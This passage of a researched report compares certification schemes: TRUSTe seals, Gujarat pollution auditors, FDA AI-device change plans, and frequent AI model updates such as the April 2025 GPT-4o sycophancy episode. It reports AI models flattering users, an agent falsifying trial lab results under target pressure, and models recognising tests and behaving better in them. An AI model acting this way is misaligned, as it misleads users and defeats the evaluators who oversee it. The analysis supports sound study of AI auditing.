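If TRUSTe's members had been no worse than other sites, about 23 of them would have failed, less than half the actual number.

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were still significantly more likely to be untrustworthy when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or email forms, and allowed for their popularity and for whether their addresses ended in .com or .org. The association was weaker than in the first comparison. Edelman ran this second test because the type of site might have explained the gap. TRUSTe's customers tended to run complex sites, while a plain page of text has no downloads or forms and so can hardly fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

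BBBOnLine, which belonged to the Better Business Bureau, examined applicants more closely than TRUSTe, which relied mainly on what they reported about themselves. BBBOnLine's applicants had to join a local branch of the bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and follow about three dozen privacy rules. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with the 16 or so expected at TRUSTe's failure rate. The evidence that its members were better than sites with no seal is weaker. At the ordinary rate, about seven would have failed, with a 7% chance of three or fewer.

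The stricter seal also attracted few customers. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it stopped accepting new applicants before Edelman published the final version of his paper in 2009. When sellers choose their certifier, a careful certifier can lose business to a quicker, more lenient one.

### TRUSTe's reply

In a September 2006 reply to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) called its process rigorous. It said that it refused 12% of applicants on average, and that every site had to change its policies, its practices or the site itself before being certified.

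Both sides' figures can be true, because we can learn little from a refusal rate without knowing who applied. Suppose 1,050 sites applied and TRUSTe refused 126 of them, or 12%, all untrustworthy. The other 924 could still include Edelman's 50 untrustworthy sites if 17% of applicants were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal.

TRUSTe also objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy, which is a real limit of the study. The seal meant that a site followed its published privacy policy and gave users notice and choice. TRUSTe's rules for websites did not restrict how much email a site sent or what software it offered. A tester gave an email address to Maxmoolah, a certified site that promised free gifts, and the address then received 485 emails a week. But Maxmoolah's privacy policy allowed it to pass addresses to other companies, so it could have met TRUSTe's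 rules and still deserved a bad rating from SiteAdvisor. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

Edelman answers that users take a seal as a general sign of good business practice. In a study that supports him, more than half of consumers wrongly assumed that the organisation behind a seal had approved the company's business practices. His comparison therefore shows that the seal was a bad guide for people who took it to mean a site was safe, though it doesn't prove that TRUSTe broke its own rules.

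At least one company certified by TRUSTe violated its own privacy policy. Gratis Internet sold the names, addresses and phone numbers of 7.2 million users, although TRUSTe had investigated it after complaints in 2004 and cleared it. TRUSTe pointed out that it had publicly expelled the company before New York's attorney general sued.

TRUSTe added that Maxmoolah and another site Edelman had criticised were no longer members, and that it had included a third on its member list by mistake. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman replied that Maxmoolah had held the seal for at least 13 months, and that some of the mistaken entries had stayed on the list for 17 months or longer. Even users who checked the list would have been misled.

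### Why sites kept paying

As the first section explained, a worthless seal can survive if users are slow to see through it or never do. If they are slow, the quality of certified sites should fall over time as worse sites exploit the seal's old reputation. Edelman checked this with old copies of TRUSTe's member list:

| Date | Certified sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 28 | 0% |
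| January 2000 | 1,467 | 1.8% |
| January 2003 | 1,208 | 2.2% |
| January 2006 | 1,554 | 3.4% |

The last figure is lower than 5.4%, probably because this list also includes less popular sites. The trend fits the theory, but Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years and had to assume that a site's behaviour had not changed. If bad sites from the 1990s had closed before SiteAdvisor could test them, the early lists would look better than they were.

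A site can profit from a seal that sways few of its visitors. Suppose a site has a million visitors a year and earns $1 from each one who registers. It recovers TRUSTe's highest fee if the seal persuades 8,000 more people to register, or 0.8% of visitors. Companies could measure the effect by showing the seal to a random half of their visitors, and hundreds of them renewed every year. An obscure site with bad practices may gain more from a seal than a famous shop, which could produce adverse selection even if TRUSTe treated every applicant alike.

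TRUSTe also had little financial reason to expel members, because it would lose their fees. Edelman found that TRUSTe had reported only two revocations in its first ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints from users since January 2003, and by its own reports none had required a member to change anything.

### When people stop believing a seal

In *Why so skeptical?*, Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024) studied how people react to bad news about a seal. They showed 757 people in the United States the website of a fictional cloud storage service with a "Trusted Cloud" seal. One group read nothing more. The others each read one of four versions of a magazine article, which described the seal as reliable or unreliable and the organisation behind it as credible or not.

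Among those who read an article, only the people who read that the seal was reliable and its issuer credible were clearly less sceptical than the rest. People who read that the seal was reliable but its issuer was not credible found the seal about as unreliable as people who read that both were bad.

The more sceptical participants felt less protected by the storage service, trusted it less, and tended to suspect it of trying to manipulate them. An honest AI developer could therefore suffer from carrying a discredited mark.

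Lins and colleagues call this a boomerang effect, but their experiment can't show that a doubtful seal is worse than none, because every participant saw the seal. They also gave participants the article, whereas few of TRUSTe's users would have looked for one.

### The missing rechecks

In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe. The agency alleged that between 2006 and January 2013 TRUSTe had failed more than 1,000 times to carry out the annual recertification promised on its website. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the yearly check was supposed to catch changes in a company's privacy policy or business model. Without it, a seal could easily be out of date.

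TRUSTe said the missed checks involved clients with multi-year agreements and made up less than 10% of the checks due in that period. Visitors had no way to tell which sites were affected, and no one knows how many of those sites would have failed. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed check.

The FTC also objected that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. In March 2015 the FTC approved a final order that prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting its corporate status or its certification process. That protects users from false promises, but a certifier could comply with such a rule by checking less often and disclosing that it does so.

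### Why a certifier may prefer to reveal little

A certifier can profit from low standards even if it never lies. Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) analyses a single certifier that sets its own fee and decides what to publish. In the markets he studies, the certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

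Suppose, for example, that products are worth anything from $0 to $100 to buyers, spread evenly across that range, and nothing to sellers who keep them. If the certifier publishes each product's exact value, it earns the most by charging a flat fee of $25. Sellers with the better half of products pay the fee, and the rest sell uncertified products for $25, their average value. The certifier earns an average of $12.50 per seller.

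Now suppose the certifier publishes only that a product has met a minimum that practically every product meets, so buyers learn almost nothing from the certificate. They will pay $50 for a certified product, which is the average value of all certified products. If they assume the worst about an uncertified product, they will pay nothing for it, so every seller is willing to pay a fee of $49. The certifier earns almost four times as much.

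The result assumes a single certifier that charges every seller the same fee, can discover true quality, and sticks to its announced rule. It also assumes that sellers know their own quality and can't change it, and that buyers are rational and understand what the certificate means.

Misinformed users probably explain TRUSTe's survival better than this prediction does, although Edelman thought TRUSTe's low standards matched the prediction. In the example, every seller buys a certificate, but fewer than one in 500 of the sites in Edelman's data carried TRUSTe's seal. TRUSTe also had a rival.

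The conclusion can also change with the assumptions. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. But he assumes that certifiers don't lie, and rating agencies could compete for customers by inflating grades. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) let sellers choose their quality. The certifier then gives sellers a reason to improve, but quality stays lower than it would if buyers could see it for themselves.

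After the financial crisis, reformers proposed flat fees so that credit rating agencies could not earn more by giving better grades. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, show that a certifier whose fee varies with the result can maximise its profit while publishing everything, but one that must charge a flat fee does so by publishing less. A government that requires a flat fee should therefore also decide what the certifier must publish.

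### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Officials in the Indian state of Gujarat specified what pollution audits had to contain, but let the factories choose and pay the auditors. From 1996, plants with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution and report to the state's pollution board. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences.

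Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. Most were textile plants, where the necessary visits and laboratory tests would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in a two-year experiment with the board. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups of almost equal size. One group kept the old system. The other got a new one:

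- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common fund instead of a fee from the plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, as judged by the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

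Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system, which made it possible to compare auditors' honesty in the two groups:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to repeat readings | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

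The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, much as restaurant scores in Los Angeles clustered at the minimum for an A. For airborne particles, 73% of auditors' readings under the old system were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a narrow pass attracts less attention from the board than an excellent result. Under the new system, the auditors' share in that range fell to 39%, still well above the 14% for repeat readings.

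About six months after the last audits, plants with the new auditors also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Some of that difference came from extremely high readings at a few plants under the old system. When the researchers limit the influence of such readings, the difference shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

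The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many remained over the limit. This is probably because the board was much more likely to punish the worst polluters. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit was therefore unlikely to face either penalty, even if its auditor reported honestly.

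### Which changes mattered

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, the common fund and the repeat readings together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They can rule out that the new system simply attracted better auditors, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations under the new one.

When the bonuses began a year later, reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trends in the two groups. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more accurate, but something else might have changed at the same time. Repeat readings may also have had an effect of their own. Auditors who had recently had a client rechecked became more accurate at plants under the old system, apparently because they realised that someone might check those too.

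Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when someone repeats a few of their readings. This argument seems plausible, but it is not a finding. A government that copied only one of the changes could not count on similar results.

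Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300 per plant. They warn that the results might weaken over a longer period, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### Auditors for AI companies

The six AI companies that have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 will choose them as Gujarat's plants used to. The first section's example can give a rough idea of how much this might matter. Gujarat's auditors passed about 65% of the readings that broke the limit under the old system (29 out of every 44) and about 14% under the new one (5 out of every 38). Suppose AI certifiers made the same errors with bad models and passed 90% of good ones:

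| What the buyer relies on | Bad share of adopted models |
|---|---|
| Mark from a certifier as lenient as Gujarat's old auditors | 23.6% |
| Mark from a certifier as strict as the new ones | 6.3% |
| Own tests, no mark | 7.9% |

A buyer who gave up his own tests for the first mark would triple the share of bad models he adopted, while with the second mark he would do slightly better than with his tests. AI auditors may be more honest than Gujarat's were. A few large audit firms with famous clients would have more reputation to lose, and Duflo and colleagues agree that this improves incentives, but they add that in the United States it has not been enough to keep reporting reliable without regulatory oversight.

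Some of the Gujarat changes would be easy to adapt. Companies could contribute to a common fund that paid auditors a fee set before anyone knew the result. An outside body could assign the auditors, as in the proposed federal clearinghouse. An auditor might need months to learn how a laboratory works, so each assignment should probably last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex audits.

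Repeat measurements could work even better for AI than for factories. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a second team can run the same tests on an exact copy of the model. If an auditor misreported ten results and the second team repeated a random 20% of the tests, the team would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of repeating at least one of those ten. This would catch a dishonest or careless auditor, but not a faulty test, such as one that the model recognises as a test.

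The White House accord also asks auditors to judge a company's controls, and many of those judgements cannot be checked against a measurement such as a pollution reading. A second team could check how many of last month's safety alerts the staff had investigated, but measuring whether the safety team could stop a profitable release would be much harder. Bonuses for accuracy might therefore lead auditors to concentrate on whatever is easiest to count.

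Honest reports may also lead to fewer changes at an AI company than they did at plants in Gujarat. The pollution board there could have a plant's electricity cut off, and had done so to about one in ten plants in the year before the experiment. The accord's commitments are voluntary, and it sends the auditor's conclusions to a committee of the company's own board. If the government wants companies to fix what auditors find, it may need to penalize serious failures as well as the moderate ones that Gujarat's pollution board tended to let pass.

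Careless developers could also stay out of a voluntary scheme, and the proposed clearinghouse has the same weakness. Even in Gujarat, where a plant that filed no audit risked closure, about 30% of plants filed none in a typical year, and the new system did not significantly change that share. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that when sellers decide whether to seek a certificate, buyers can learn from its absence. Publishing the names of developers that declined to join or left would make it easier for buyers to do so.

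## GPT-4o in April 2025: a model changed under the same name

TRUSTe promised to recheck its members once a year, but even a monthly check of a chatbot could miss a serious fault, because a developer can introduce one and remove it within a week. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, which it had offered in ChatGPT since May 2024.

### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. In the 25 April entry of its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI promised better timing in saving memories and better problem-solving in science and mathematics, but did not warn users that the new version would flatter them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model's replies also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see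 that something was wrong, and that night it limited the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback from ChatGPT's users, who then numbered 500 million a week. Its second account, on 2 May, explained how this happened. Late in training, the model writes answers, several signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. This signal and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

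Before release, OpenAI put its models through four kinds of check:

- Automated tests covered skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation, and the results for this update generally looked good.
- Safety tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.
- A small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- Expert testers talked to it at length, and some said that its behaviour felt slightly off.

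No test at this stage measured flattery, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. The testers were more worried about the change in tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI weighed good test results against this vague unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

### What an approval from 2024 would have meant

Suppose a certifier had approved GPT-4o at its launch. By 2 May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. In the first section's example, where each update has a 5% chance of making a good model bad, five updates lower the chance that a model with the approval mark is good from 87.5% to 68%. A buyer in the last week of April would have seen the approved name on a version the certifier had never examined.

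OpenAI's tests of mathematics and coding gave no cause for concern, so an approval mark for coding skill would probably not have misled anyone. But a counselling service would have been badly wrong to take the mark as a sign that GPT-4o was safe for distressed clients.

Retesting might not have helped the counselling service. A certifier with tests like OpenAI's would have approved the update, and one that took 30 days would have announced its result more than three weeks after OpenAI withdrew it. To catch such a fault, a certifier needs to check the current version with a test that can detect it.

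### What can change after a test

A model's weights are the numbers set in training, and most people would call new weights an update. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content.

A developer can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to make answers shorter. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line four days after adding it. Developers also adjust how long a model thinks before answering. In January 2026 OpenAI accidentally reduced the thinking time for the longer setting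 of GPT-5.2 Thinking, and took 25 days to restore it.

Filters and monitors are separate programs that watch what a model does. OpenAI added a monitor for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of GPT-6 Astra with tools. If OpenAI changed that monitor's sensitivity, customers could get different results from identical weights.

In autumn 2025, ChatGPT was routing sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to slower reasoning models even if the user had chosen a faster one. That October, OpenAI started routing them to an updated GPT-5 Instant instead.

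The software that runs a model on the developer's computers can also go wrong. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes faults that overlapped in August and early September 2025:

- Anthropic's system sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, this affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- Badly configured servers corrupted some of the text produced by three Claude models.
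- A bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

If a certifier had kept an exact copy of the weights and tested it on its own machines, it would have found nothing wrong.

Finally, customers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions.

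A buyer can guard against some of these changes by requesting a version with a date in its name, instead of using a name that the developer can reassign to a newer version. This is possible mainly through an API, the interface that companies use to build a model into their own software.

| What changes | Can the buyer see it? | Does fixing a dated version prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | If the developer announces it | Yes, until the developer retires the version |
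| System prompt | Sometimes, in release notes | Mostly, if the buyer writes his own prompt |
| Filters and monitors | Rarely | No |
| Routing | Partly, since ChatGPT names the active model if asked | Mostly, except for mistakes |
| Serving software | Only through worse answers | No |
| Customer's fine-tuning | Yes, if he did it himself | No |

Anthropic's 2026 changes to Claude Code did not affect the API, but its 2025 faults did, according to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Even a customer with a fixed version could therefore have received bad answers in 2025.

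People who use a finished product such as ChatGPT have less control. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, four months after launching it, and existing conversations continued automatically on newer models.

The product can also behave differently from the API version that a certifier would find easiest to test. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with a simulated user who showed signs of delusion or believed in conspiracies. The API version of GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o in ChatGPT, such as flattering the user and reinforcing delusions. OpenAI had offered that API version specifically so that people could evaluate ChatGPT's behaviour.

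### Faster than the tests

OpenAI released or updated models in its main GPT family at least 18 times between December 2025 and November 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, *ChatGPT release notes*, *Deployment safety* page and other announcements. This counts models launched together as one release and leaves out voice and image models and changes to thinking time.

| Period | New models | Announced updates |
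|---|---|---|
| December to February | GPT-5.2; GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 Instant, twice |
| March to May | GPT-5.3 Instant; GPT-5.4 Thinking; GPT-5.4 mini; GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.3 Instant; GPT-5.5 Instant |
| June to September | GPT-5.6 Sol; GPT-6 Astra; GPT-6 Sol and Luna; GPT-6.1 Sol | None found |
| October and November | GPT-6.1 Terra; GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | GPT-6 Sol and Luna; GPT-6 Luna again |

The table lists 18 items from a single company in a year, or about one every three weeks. US officials may have up to 30 days with a covered model before its first limited release. If each item got a full 30-day test, a team testing one at a time would need 540 days to test them all.

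Some periods were busier than the average. OpenAI changed its quick-answering Instant model on 22 January, 10 February, 3 March and 16 March 2026. The first three versions lasted 19, 21 and 13 days, so a 30-day test of any of them would have ended after its replacement. A small change, such as a new line in a system prompt, shouldn't need a month of testing, but the certifier would have to decide which changes were small. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o episode that no launch is small.

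### How far versions move

Frequent updates would matter less if new versions were reliably at least as safe as old ones. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compared nine pairs of older and newer models in 40 scenarios that put agents under pressure to reach a target at the expense of an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one, an agent that had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial found only 30, so it falsified the laboratory results of 25 others.

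The newer model broke the rules less often in five pairs and more often in four. Only two of the changes were too large to put down to chance, and both were for the worse. GPT's rate rose from 6.3% in version 5.1 to 21.2% in version 5.5, and Grok's from 40.0% in version 4.1 to 62.8% in version 4.20. With a threshold of 10%, GPT-5.1 would have earned a mark that GPT-5.5 did not deserve. Li and colleagues recommend their benchmark for comparing versions of the same model, but they do not think it can support a general safety certificate.

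Other measurements also show newer versions doing better in some cases and worse in others. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 8% more often against newer GPT models and 10% more often against newer Claude models, but 7% less often against Pixtral and 5% less often against Qwen. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found attack success rates of 19.0%, 33.7% and 12.3% for Google's Gemma 2, 3 and 4, though with only three runs per model. In *HelpBench* (2026), which scores advice on privacy, safety and security, most scores moved by between −3% and +2% from one version to the next, while one Qwen model improved by 16%.

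Most of these comparisons involve models with different names, so buyers can at least tell that the model has changed. Kirgis and colleagues found a large shift in a model whose name stayed the same. In August 2025, the API version of ChatGPT's GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in the test conversations. By early October, the balance had reversed. They conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" if the deployed model can change so much overnight. That seems too strong, because this change was an improvement, and an update that OpenAI released on 3 October may well explain it.

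OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-5 Instant before and after that update, using deliberately difficult conversations for the first two measures:

| Measure | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers to users with signs of psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Acceptable answers on emotional dependence | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Correct answers to factual questions | 46% | 44% |
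| Invented answers to factual questions | 49% | 52% |

The first two tests did not exist when OpenAI released the August version. A certifier could have approved that version with good reason, and a buyer who then stayed on it for safety would have kept the model that was more dangerous for distressed users. A buyer who wanted only factual answers would have done slightly worse by updating.

The next Instant model, in November, scored slightly worse than the October version on both mental health and emotional dependence, but better than the August version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025).

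### Four rules for a changing model

A certifier could bind the mark to one version, so that it lapses when the developer makes a change the approval doesn't cover. If the certifier had approved the earlier version of GPT-4o, the model would have lost its mark on 24 April and regained it a few days later, when OpenAI restored that version. But a model would also lose its mark when the developer repaired it. In October 2025, a helpline that could use only marked models would have had to keep the August version of GPT-5 Instant until the certifier approved its replacement. An exception for urgent repairs would help, but the developer would usually decide what counted as a repair, and OpenAI thought its April update to GPT-4o was an improvement.

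An expiry date is simpler, and any buyer can check it. It would also make certifiers retest models using newer tests, such as the mental-health test that did not exist in August 2025. But models don't change on a fixed schedule. The April fault appeared and disappeared within a week, and the Instant model went through five versions between 11 December and 16 March. A six-month mark could have stayed on all five, and it would also expire after six months on a model that had not changed.

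The mark could instead cover the company's process for testing and releasing updates, so that new versions would not need new approval. But OpenAI's process in April 2025 included automated tests, safety tests, expert testers and a trial with real users, and an auditor could easily have approved it. PIP's certificate for breast implants had a similar weakness.

A process mark would be more useful if it also reflected how quickly a company notices and reverses its mistakes. OpenAI took less than a week to do this with both GPT-4o and o4-mini. One of Anthropic's 2025 faults lasted from 5 August to 4 September, and The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted it took too long to notice the problems. But a company that never noticed its mistakes would have none on record, so the auditor would need other evidence, such as customer complaints.

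Continuous testing would check every update. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running AI systems safely, recommends testing with a fixed set of requests, to catch old faults that return, and a fresh set, to find new ones. The Gemma study suggests that the fresh set matters, because only 1.4% to 7.9% of successful attacks on one generation also worked on another. A new model could therefore resist every attack in an old test and still be easy to misuse.

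*RADE* also proposes a simple measure of change between version *t* and the next:

*D* = the probability that *g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)

Here *x* is a request, and *g* is the type of response a version gives, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. Suppose the old version refuses 100 of 1,000 requests. The new version answers 40 of those but refuses 20 that the old one answered. The refusal rate falls only from 10% to 8%, but *D* is 6%, because 60 requests got a different type of response. An examiner can read those 60 to judge whether the changes were improvements.

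This measure could have missed the GPT-4o update. It counts both flattering and honest responses as answers, so *D* could have been zero. *RADE* acknowledges this limit and recommends also scoring the content of answers, but that would have caught the fault only if someone had thought to score flattery.

Frequent tests also produce false alarms, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave different answers to the same question 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. A certifier could repeat the questions to reduce this problem. Stopping models from recognising a test and behaving better in it is harder, and OpenAI lists this behaviour as a limitation of its own evaluations of GPT-6 Astra. Testing every update also gives the developer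 many more chances to learn what the certifier's questions look like and train the next version on them.

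## AI medical devices and cryptographic software: two ways to handle updates

Two US programmes have almost opposite rules for which updates end an approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve an AI medical device together with a range of future changes to it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) certifies exact versions of cryptographic software, which encrypts data and checks identities.

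### How the FDA authorises AI devices

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries on 5 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), and the agency cautions that the list is not comprehensive. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) notes that none of the devices used generative AI or a large language model. The FDA's experience is therefore with narrower products than ChatGPT, such as software that looks for signs of one disease on a scan.

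About 96% of the entries came through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. Another 40 were new kinds of device with no predicate and took the De Novo route. Only 21 went through premarket approval, the strictest route.

A maker using the 510(k) route does not have to test its device in a prospective study, which follows patients from the start. It may instead run the software on old scans with known diagnoses, and some makers report no clinical validation. Equivalence is also a relative standard, so if the predicate was never tested on patients either, the new device can inherit its weaknesses.

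### The change plan, step by step

A maker normally has to file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For AI devices cleared in 2025, the median time to clearance was 142 days, according to the *2025 Year in Review* from Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers.

In December 2022 Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change plan. The details are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which is not legally binding. The FDA's August 2025 version keeps the same three parts:

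1. The maker describes each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It might plan to retrain the software on new data, accept images from another model of scanner, or improve results for a group of patients within the approved use. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes.
2. The maker sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing it and releasing the update. It fixes the pass marks in advance.
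3. The maker assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how its tests will control the risks.

Under a plan the FDA has authorised, the maker can release a listed change only if it passes the agreed tests, and it keeps the evidence in its own records. A significant change that is not on the list will probably need a new submission, and so will most changes to the plan itself. The device must also keep its intended use, so software authorised to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays could not be updated to detect lung cancer.

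The FDA will consider plans in which the software updates itself or different hospitals get different updates. Two hospitals could then own the same authorised product and get different answers from it. The FDA therefore recommends using the labelling to mention the plan and explain how users will hear about changes.

This approach depends on trust in the maker, because the FDA does not intend to review changes again when they are made under a plan. But a device that departs from its plan generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale.

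### An update to lung software

Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change plan. Its developers then added a second AI model that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and they made this change without a new submission. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, compared the two versions on the 300 patients from the original study:

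| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among 83 patients with the disease | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Correct among 217 patients without it | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

The versions disagreed about ten patients, and the new one was right about eight of them. That is encouraging, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time if the versions were equally good.

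The pass marks show how much leeway a plan can allow. The new version had to identify more than 30% of patients with the disease and clear more than 80% of those without it, as the original had. It could be no more than ten percentage points worse than the original on either measure.

The fixed minimum and the comparison with the original both help keep small losses from adding up. If the developers had to compare each version only with the one before, and each could lose three percentage points, the share of patients with the disease whom Fibresolve identified could fall from 41% to 26% after five updates, without any single update looking much worse than the last. For a similar reason, a maker that uses another company's device as its predicate must compare its own device with the version the FDA authorised, before any changes made under a plan.

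Using the same patients again costs less and makes the comparison more precise, since both versions are tested on equally hard cases. But if a developer tests version after version on the same 300 patients, it may choose the one that happens to suit those patients. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues kept these patients out of the training data and acknowledge that their test was not a new, independent one.

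### Few devices have a plan

Patryk Dabek and colleagues found predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). Other counts are higher, but in all of them most devices have no plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 plans among 168 devices in 2024, and Innolitics found 30 among 295 in 2025. Those two counts total 58, so Dabek and colleagues either missed some plans or used a stricter definition. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) found that 12 of 86 records from the second quarter of 2026 mentioned a plan.

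Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and say the barriers are still unidentified. One may be that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* argues that this foresight is often impossible for innovative devices. Some makers can also use a quicker alternative, the "special" 510(k), which is an abbreviated submission for changes to a maker's own product. Twelve of the devices cleared in the second quarter of 2026 used one.

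A hospital may struggle to find out what a plan allows. Dabek and colleagues found that only 72% of the plans had public records covering all four recommended elements: the changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the maker would notify users.

### Recalls after authorisation

In an FDA recall, a maker may take a product back or correct it where it is, for instance with new software. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (JAMA Health Forum, 2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 authorised AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls.

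Makers began 79 of the recalls (43%) within a year of authorisation, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. But about 97% of the devices had no recall in their first year, and 92% had none in five years.

After adjusting for company type, date and medical specialty, Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If the link is causal, the FDA could prevent some recalls by asking for more evidence first. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not been through clinical trials. That alone is weak evidence, because most devices that were never recalled probably hadn't either. The odds ratio is stronger evidence because it compares the two groups.

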